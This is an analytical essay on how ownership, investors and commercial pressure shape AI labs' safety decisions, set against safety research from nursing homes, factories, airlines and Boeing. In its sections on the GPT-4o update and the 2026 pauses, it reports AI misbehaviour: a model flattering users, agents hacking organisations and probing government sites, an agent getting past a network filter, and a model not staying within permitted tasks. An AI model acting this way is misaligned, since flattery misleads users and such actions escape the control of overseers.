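Investors can demand changes that a parent company would order. In 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank led a $40bn funding round for OpenAI on the condition that OpenAI restructure its for-profit arm by the end of the year. If it missed the deadline, the total could fall to $20bn. OpenAI already wanted to restructure, but the risk of losing $20bn left it less free to choose its own form of governance. The attorneys general pushed the other way, and in May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control.

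The cloud companies have less formal power over these labs than a parent company would. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares, and Amazon committed $8bn to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. But they profit when a lab uses more computing power. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5bn in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30bn of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). That is at least $6 of computing sold for every dollar invested. A long pause in training or a cautious launch would reduce the lab's need for that computing, which such an investor would notice even without a vote.

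The need to grow probably matters more. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing, or 12 years of revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Anthropic can pay this only if it keeps growing very fast. By comparison, Alphabet's commitments of $1.08 trillion equal about two years of its revenue.

The two companies' growth rates give a rough idea of the difference. Anthropic took in $16.8bn between July and September 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, so its weekly revenue was rising by about $37m every week. Google Search takes in nearly four times as much but grows 12% a year, so its weekly revenue rises by only about $11m every week. If a delayed launch stopped all growth for one week, Anthropic's weekly revenue would be $37m lower than otherwise, and Google Search's $11m lower, until each caught up. No single delay would stop all growth,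 and a company growing 45% a quarter may catch up quickly. But the lab without a parent seems to have the larger v, the gain from each week of being early.

Anthropic has enough money for now. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131bn, and the share sale raised about $79bn more. The company could survive a delay of many months if customers and investors believed growth would resume.

The founders' interests are harder to judge. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth $20bn at the offering price, so a setback that lowered the share price by 1% would cost each of them $200m. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which should make them care less about personal wealth, though they may still want to have more to give away. The employees, whose votes count in overruling the trust, also tend to own shares.

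### The update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly found that it praised almost anything they told it, including a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had changed several things at once, and one change rewarded the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. People tend to like agreement, and the new reward weakened another that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update because the other results were good, a decision it later called wrong.

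The decision resembles Google's launch of Bard, when managers also went ahead despite employees' objections. OpenAI sold no advertising in ChatGPT at the time, but its training rewarded behaviour one would expect from a firm that sells attention. A subscription business also benefits when people enjoy the product and come back. However, OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what it had done wrong, while X kept charging for abusive edits of photographs.

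No evidence shows that a deadline caused this failure. The evidence of haste is better for GPT-4o's original launch on 13 May 2024. The Washington Post reported in July that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week, and that staff had received invitations to a launch party before the tests were over. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. The launch came the day before Google's annual developer conference, just as Google had announced Bard the day before Microsoft's Bing event.

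### Advertisements in ChatGPT

In 2024 Altman described advertising as "a last resort" for OpenAI. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on American adults who used the free version or the cheapest plan. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers, and leave them out of conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

Advertisements give OpenAI a second reason to want longer conversations, though they also pay for free access and aren't a safety failure. A rich parent company seems to reduce commercial pressure here, since Google could afford to keep advertisements out of its Gemini assistant at the time. But Google was already selling them in AI Mode, so the comparison makes it look slightly better than it should.

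### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of a more powerful model if it didn't have adequate safeguards ready. It dropped that promise in the third version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy relies instead on published safety plans and reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

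A reasonable argument for the change is that a lab that stops alone may be replaced by one that cares less about safety, with no benefit to the world. The leader in the race model reasons the same way. But if two labs are level and both follow Anthropic's rule, neither stops, no matter how dangerous their models become. Anthropic also judges for itself how far ahead it is. OpenAI had added a similar exception to its policy in 2025.

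Anthropic made the change in the month it raised $30bn from investors, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. Its dispute with the Pentagon was also reaching a crisis at the time. Nobody has shown that the fundraising or the dispute caused the change. Competition is enough to explain it, because the new exception applies only when a competitor is close behind or ahead.

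The episode is strong evidence against the idea that independence protects a lab's commitments. Anthropic had no parent company, had a trust meant to defend its mission, and had put its own promise in writing. It still gave up the promise when keeping it might have become expensive.

### The pauses of 2026

Both labs slowed down later that year, at some cost to themselves.

| Date in 2026 | What the lab did | What came before |
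|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Its own finding that the model was very good at hacking |
| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July |
| August | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | Its models' intrusions into three organisations during tests |
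| September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools | An agent in training got past a network filter |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its permitted tasks |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the dates of its August pauses, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the dates of its own. Press Trust of India linked OpenAI's September pause to the filter incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra.

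OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of restraint here. The model had a reported safety fault, whereas Google held back Gemini 3.5 Pro apparently because it was bad at coding. OpenAI had already planned the launch and gave it up while its rivals were still releasing models.

Most of the other pauses followed an incident. By then the lab knew that its safeguards had failed and that journalists and senators would ask about them. In the release inequality, the incident raised the lab's estimate of d, the benefit of more testing, and probably of k as well. Learning from an accident is better than ignoring it, but pausing only after accidents doesn't prevent the first one. The August pause may also have been too short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later, and had the filter incident on 20 September.

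Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before any public harm occurred, so the labs can act on a test result alone. This was also the easier kind of restraint, because Anthropic could keep training and sell the model to selected customers.

### Who wants to slow down

On 12 September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside the labs, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Zuckerberg thought labs had enough reason to be careful without coordinating. Hassabis had proposed in July that an American-led body should be able to coordinate a slowdown.

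Ownership doesn't explain these positions very well. Hassabis ran a lab inside an advertising company, yet he wanted a body that could slow everyone down. The other three had selfish reasons for their views. Amodei's and Altman's labs were ahead and might have gained from a slowdown that fixed everyone's position, while Zuckerberg's lab was behind. Self-interest explains Hassabis's view less well, since Google was behind too.

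The outside evaluators could be useful even without a general slowdown. They could check whether a lab finished its tests before a launch, which the public had to take on trust with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But someone inside the lab would still have to act on their findings.

Mowshowitz reads the stock market filing as confirmation that Anthropic won't slow down by itself. In the filing, Anthropic also describes AI that helps build its successors as central to its business, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. But on the day of the listing, Amodei said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He also promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that a model was safe. This is hard to reconcile with a policy under which Anthropic is excused from pausing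 when it has no lead. Unless Anthropic rewrites the policy, the written exception should carry more weight than his speech.

### Do safety grades follow ownership?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. The institute's staff collect public documents and companies' questionnaire answers, and independent experts then grade each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for controlling AI more capable than people. In the newest edition, published in July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies, and Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six areas, according to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. The industry again did very badly on existential safety, the area that covers loss of control.

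The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and gave these overall grades, on a scale from A to F.

| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Parent company? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | No |
| OpenAI | C+ | No |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes |
| xAI | D | Hard to classify, since it owned X |
| Z.ai (China) | D | No |
| Meta | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek (China) | D | Hard to classify, since a hedge fund backs it |
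| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D− | Yes |

The two best grades went to labs without a parent company. But Google DeepMind's grade was much closer to theirs than to Meta's, and Z.ai, which also has no parent, did no better than Meta. Excluding the two companies that are hard to classify, randomly shuffling the other six grades puts the labs without a parent at least this far ahead 15% of the time. A company's country and the attitude of whoever runs it each explain the grades about as well as ownership does.

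The index has other weaknesses. Companies score higher for publishing policies and answering questions, so a careful but secretive lab would do badly. A handful of experts choose the grades, and others might weigh the same evidence differently. The index also doesn't measure whether a company cut its tests short to launch a week earlier. The institute has a possible conflict of interest, because Jaan Tallinn, one of its co-founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. This probably didn't decide the ranking, since outside experts award the grades.

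A good grade is also little evidence of how customers use a model. Krishan reports that the reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a girls' school in Iran. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system. The grades also don't show that the leading companies are improving. In the week of the July edition, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that they had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

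### Five days in November 2023

Supporters of oversight by a trust or foundation argue that managers under pressure need someone who can overrule them. A director with no shares loses no money when a launch is delayed. Managers who know that such a director can dismiss them may also be more careful from the start, so the trust or foundation could be useful even if it never blocked anything. The counterargument is that a lab consists of its researchers and computers, and a board controls neither if the staff can leave and a cloud company will hire them.

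In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the business, and investors had no vote. On 17 November four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave almost no details. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did, and offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86bn, which the crisis put at risk. Within five days the directors agreed to take Altman back, and most of them left the board.

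The board had the legal authority to remove Altman, but it still lost the dispute. Microsoft didn't own OpenAI, but it could offer the staff jobs and computing power, which gave it more influence that week than a board vote would have. The staff probably had mixed motives. Some of them would have lost a fortune, many admired Altman, and almost none had heard a good explanation for his removal.

The episode was a poor test of safety oversight, however. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for the new board, found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Nobody asked the staff to accept a delay because a model had failed its tests. A board that published a failed test and postponed one launch might well have kept their support, since they would have kept their jobs and their chief executive.

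OpenAI's present structure is somewhat better suited to that kind of decision, because the Safety and Security Committee can halt a single model without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's trust would have to change the board, and if it used a new board to remove Amodei, it would face much the same alliance that defeated OpenAI's directors. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, Anthropic's founders and employees could resist by voting, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign in 2023.

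## Ownership and safety in other industries

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of a parent company. Economists who study other industries have far more data, because thousands of nursing homes, factories and warehouses have changed owners while government agencies recorded deaths and injuries.

A simple comparison would still mislead, because investors don't choose firms at random. A nursing home may have a high death rate after a sale because it was badly run before. The better studies therefore follow the same workplace before and after a sale, and compare the change with that at similar workplaces that nobody bought. If injuries fall from 7 to 6 per 100 workers at factories with a new owner, and from 7 to 6.5 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale is a fall of 0.5 injuries per 100 workers. This assumes that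 both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales.

### Deaths in nursing homes

Private equity funds buy companies, mostly with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them after three to seven years. Their managers typically keep 20% of the profit. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) compares 1,674 American nursing homes that such funds bought in 128 deals with other for-profit homes. It uses records of 4.2 million patients on Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. About one in six of these patients died during their first short stay or the following 90 days.

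After a sale, the death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, about 2% of its usual level. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients, with less dementia and depression, which would hide some of the damage from worse care.

Gupta and colleagues used distance to separate the effect of ownership from differences in how ill patients already were. Most people choose a home nearby, and those who happen to live closer to a private equity home than to another one are no more or less ill than others. Among the half of patients who lived relatively near a private equity home, 24% went to one, compared with 4% of the rest. Suppose the death rate was 0.4 percentage points higher in the nearer half (an invented figure). If ownership explains that gap, all of it comes from the extra 20% of patients who went to private equity homes, so going to one would raise a patient's risk of death by 0.4 ÷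 0.2 = 2 percentage points.

The actual calculation, which controls for much more, also gives about 2 percentage points, or 11% of the usual death rate. That implies about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years. At 0.3 points the total would be about 3,400, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the distance method is reliable. Gupta and colleagues kept the 11% figure when they published the paper in a finance journal in 2024.

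The 11% increase applies to patients who go to a home because it is close, and who may have less help choosing a good one. A further analysis suggested the average patient faced a similar increase, although some did slightly better under private equity.

The homes' staffing fits this result. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, while the number of registered nurses rose. Deaths rose by 14% among the healthier patients, who depend more on the assistants' attention, and by 8% among the sickest. Interest payments more than tripled. The effect also appeared in the five largest deals, where the chains stayed about the same size, so it doesn't come only from small homes joining large companies.

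Other studies found less harm. An earlier study of five chains in Ohio also used distance and found little decline in quality, though it didn't examine deaths. Another found that private equity owners increased nursing hours where homes faced strong competition and reduced them elsewhere. During the Covid pandemic, private equity homes did as well as others or better. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that funds choose which homes to buy, so their result may not apply to homes that funds wouldn't buy.

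They left nonprofit homes out because a nonprofit may have goals other than profit. Many earlier studies have found worse care in for-profit homes than in nonprofit ones, according to Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021). This comparison is closer to the choice DeepMind's founders faced, but it is harder to interpret because nonprofit homes may attract different patients and staff.

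### Injuries in factories and mines

Private equity seems to have had the opposite effect on workers at companies that had been listed on the stock market. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, examined 395 workplaces at 114 listed American companies that funds bought between 1997 and 2007. They matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, and compared injuries in the four years before and after the sale.

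Yearly injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees relative to the matched workplaces, or 11–15% of the earlier rate. The fall began in the second year and lasted until at least the fourth. The two groups had similar injury rates and trends before the sale, which makes the comparison more convincing.

Government inspectors who arrived without warning also found serious violations 22–29% less often than before, relative to similar workplaces, which suggests that the new owners were not simply reporting fewer injuries. The owners also did not just close the most dangerous sites, since they cut more jobs at the safer ones.

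Cohn and colleagues found no change in injuries at 108 workplaces whose owners had been private companies before the sale. That sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the contrast with workplaces whose owners had been publicly traded suggests that leaving the stock market helped. A former private equity executive, giving a flattering account of his own industry, told them that his firm sometimes planned for profits to fall for two years after a purchase, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues linked the fall in injuries to relief from short-term market pressure. By 2020 they called such conclusions speculative, because the companies most exposed to that pressure also differed in other ways.

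Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety at American coal mines got worse under publicly listed owners, mainly at the mines whose productivity rose most. The decline was concentrated where the previous private owner had strong local ties. Perhaps an owner who lives near the mine faces consequences from an accident that don't appear in the company's accounts.

### Profit targets and thin margins

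If the stock market makes workplaces more dangerous, the effect should be strongest when a company is about to miss its profit forecast. Caskey and Ozel (2017) tested this in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, using injury records that American employers had to report. The data included more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 firms between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

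Researchers looked for firms that met analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share, on the theory that many had put pressure on some part of the business to do so. Injury rates at these firms were 5–15% higher than at firms that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. Magelssen (2017) puts the difference at roughly 12%. Workloads also rose, and discretionary spending, which includes safety training, fell.

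This design can't fully separate the effect of the pressure from the effects of other traits of firms that tend to narrowly beat their forecasts, because Caskey and Ozel could control only for differences they could measure. But some firms presumably cut corners and still missed their forecasts, and counting them in the comparison group would make the estimate too low.

Later studies have found similar patterns elsewhere. UCLA Anderson Review cites one in which injuries were 10% higher at companies targeted by short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. In another study it cites, firms close to their forecast released 15% more toxic material.

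Lack of money can affect safety too, whoever owns the firm. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, analysed 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, so that the cost of an accident couldn't explain the low profit. An increase in the margin of 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents.

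That estimate is imprecise, but the link became stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, so it can't be explained by some airlines having managers who are good at both profits and safety. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, and she found no clear effect among the largest. She suggests that large airlines could finance safety more easily, or that government inspectors watched them more closely. This is mildly reassuring about a firm as rich as Alphabet, but less so about a lab that needs to raise money every year.

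Rose also looked at minor incidents, which airlines report themselves. Among the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. These airlines may have flown less safely in profitable years, or reported more honestly. Comparisons of AI labs have the same problem, because a lab that discloses every time a model escapes from a test can look worse than one that stays quiet.

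BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's analysis of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their goal, and each 10% of distance from the goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. This complicates Rose's earlier result, which implies that an airline doing very badly should be the most dangerous. Madsen's result is closer to Caskey and Ozel's, and it makes some sense, because a manager who will miss a target by a wide margin gains little from cancelling a training course.

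These findings apply most directly to Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which report to investors every quarter. Anthropic joined them in November 2026. Its founders have voting control, but analysts still publish forecasts and employees still watch the share price.

### From a cost target to a crash

Accident investigations can sometimes show what managers decide under pressure, which statistics can't. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. Cohn and colleagues cite the official finding that managers had cut the replacement of a pressure valve from draft budgets in each of the two years before the explosion because of intense pressure to reduce costs. The valve's failure contributed to the explosion.

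Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a rival's product. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its main short-haul airliner that used much less fuel. Boeing was considering an all-new aircraft, which would have taken years longer than updating the 737. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. Boeing decided that summer to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

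The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilot's input. The Democratic majority on the US House transportation committee reported in September 2020, after an investigation, that Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1m per aircraft if regulators required such training.

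In 2013 Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and more training. Boeing later made the software more powerful but let it act on the reading of a single sensor, and pilots' manuals didn't explain it. False readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. (Indonesian investigators also blamed poor maintenance and the crew's response for the Lion Air crash, so the cost target wasn't the only cause.)

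The aircraft could become less safe without anyone at Boeing choosing to make it so. Being candid about the software could have put the pilot-training target at risk, so employees had a reason to describe the software in a way that would attract less attention. Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which delayed the model card, was a much milder case of the same thing.

Outside inspection was weak. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, yet the FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

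Boeing, which had no parent company, hurried when a rival threatened an established product, as Google did after ChatGPT. It also bore a large share of the loss, including a settlement of more than $2.5bn with the Justice Department and a 20-month grounding in the United States. A firm can therefore have strong financial reasons to be careful and still take a disastrous risk if the people who know about the danger have reasons not to mention it. The release inequality assumes that the firm knows how much its tests would reduce the danger, but Boeing's managers seem to have badly underestimated that reduction.

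### Why the effects differ

| Setting | Change or pressure | Result | Who suffers the harm | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes (Gupta and colleagues) | Purchase by private equity | 11% more deaths | Frail patients | Families and inspectors, with difficulty |
| Listed companies (Cohn and colleagues) | Purchase by private equity | 11–15% fewer injuries | Workers | Employers, insurers and inspectors |
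| Listed companies (Caskey and Ozel) | Profit close to the forecast | 5–15% more injuries | Workers | Employers, insurers and unions |
| Airlines (Rose) | Higher profit margin | 7.4% fewer accidents | Passengers and crew | Almost everyone |

The same type of owner appears to have made nursing homes deadlier and other workplaces safer. A plausible reason is that a firm bears more of the harm from a workplace injury than from poor nursing care. When a worker is injured, the employer loses working time, pays higher insurance premiums and may be fined, so an owner who wants to raise the company's value has a reason to prevent injuries. Medicare pays a nursing home a fixed amount per day regardless of the quality of care, and patients hardly respond to published ratings, so an owner who wants to raise the home's value can cut care without losing many patients.

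The contrast between the two studies could have other explanations. For example, workers can also leave more easily than a patient with dementia can. Differences within a single study are better evidence. In the nursing home study, quality declined mainly in the homes that depended most on Medicare. At firms close to their profit forecast, injuries rose less where unions were strong, where insurance premiums responded more to injury claims, and where the firm did more business with the government, which checks bidders' safety records. All three make it harder for a manager to save money at the workers' expense.

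In the nursing home study, staffing was better in competitive markets, whereas AI safety researchers usually treat competition as a danger. Competition can improve safety when customers are able to judge it and go elsewhere. The banks and hospitals that objected to Microsoft's Recall feature could do both, unlike the teenagers using Meta's companion chatbots.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

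These studies compare private equity with other owners, listed companies with private ones, and the same companies in easier and harder years. None compares a subsidiary with an independent firm. They are good evidence that owners and financial targets can change safety, but they are not direct evidence about a lab whose parent sells search advertising. Most of them also concern the safety of a firm's own workers, who have more ways to penalize the firm for harm than a stranger misled by a chatbot does.

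Rose had nearly 1,000 accidents to analyse. Employers in the American injury survey had to keep a log of every injury that needed more than first aid. Nobody keeps a comparable log of people who delayed seeing a doctor because of an AI Overview. Google could measure serious errors in its answers if it wanted to, so for product harm, AI differs from these industries mostly in record-keeping. The incident reports that European law now requires may eventually give economists incidents to count, though perhaps too few to compare owners.

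The industries also had inspectors with enforcement powers. An American workplace inspector can arrive unannounced and issue a fine, and the FAA can ground every aircraft of a type. Estimates from such industries therefore measure the effect of ownership where inspectors already limit the worst behaviour. Where inspection is weaker, an owner's wish to cut corners or to be careful could have a larger effect.

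This evidence is hardest to apply to severe risks from AI, because they have no accident rate. An owner who sees 7 injuries per 100 workers can try to reduce them to 6. After the first crash, the FAA had a known fault and a numerical forecast of further crashes, but it still didn't ground the aircraft until after the second. A lab deciding whether to release a model that might cause mass harm would have no earlier accident, known fault or forecast to go on, and might not get a second chance to act.
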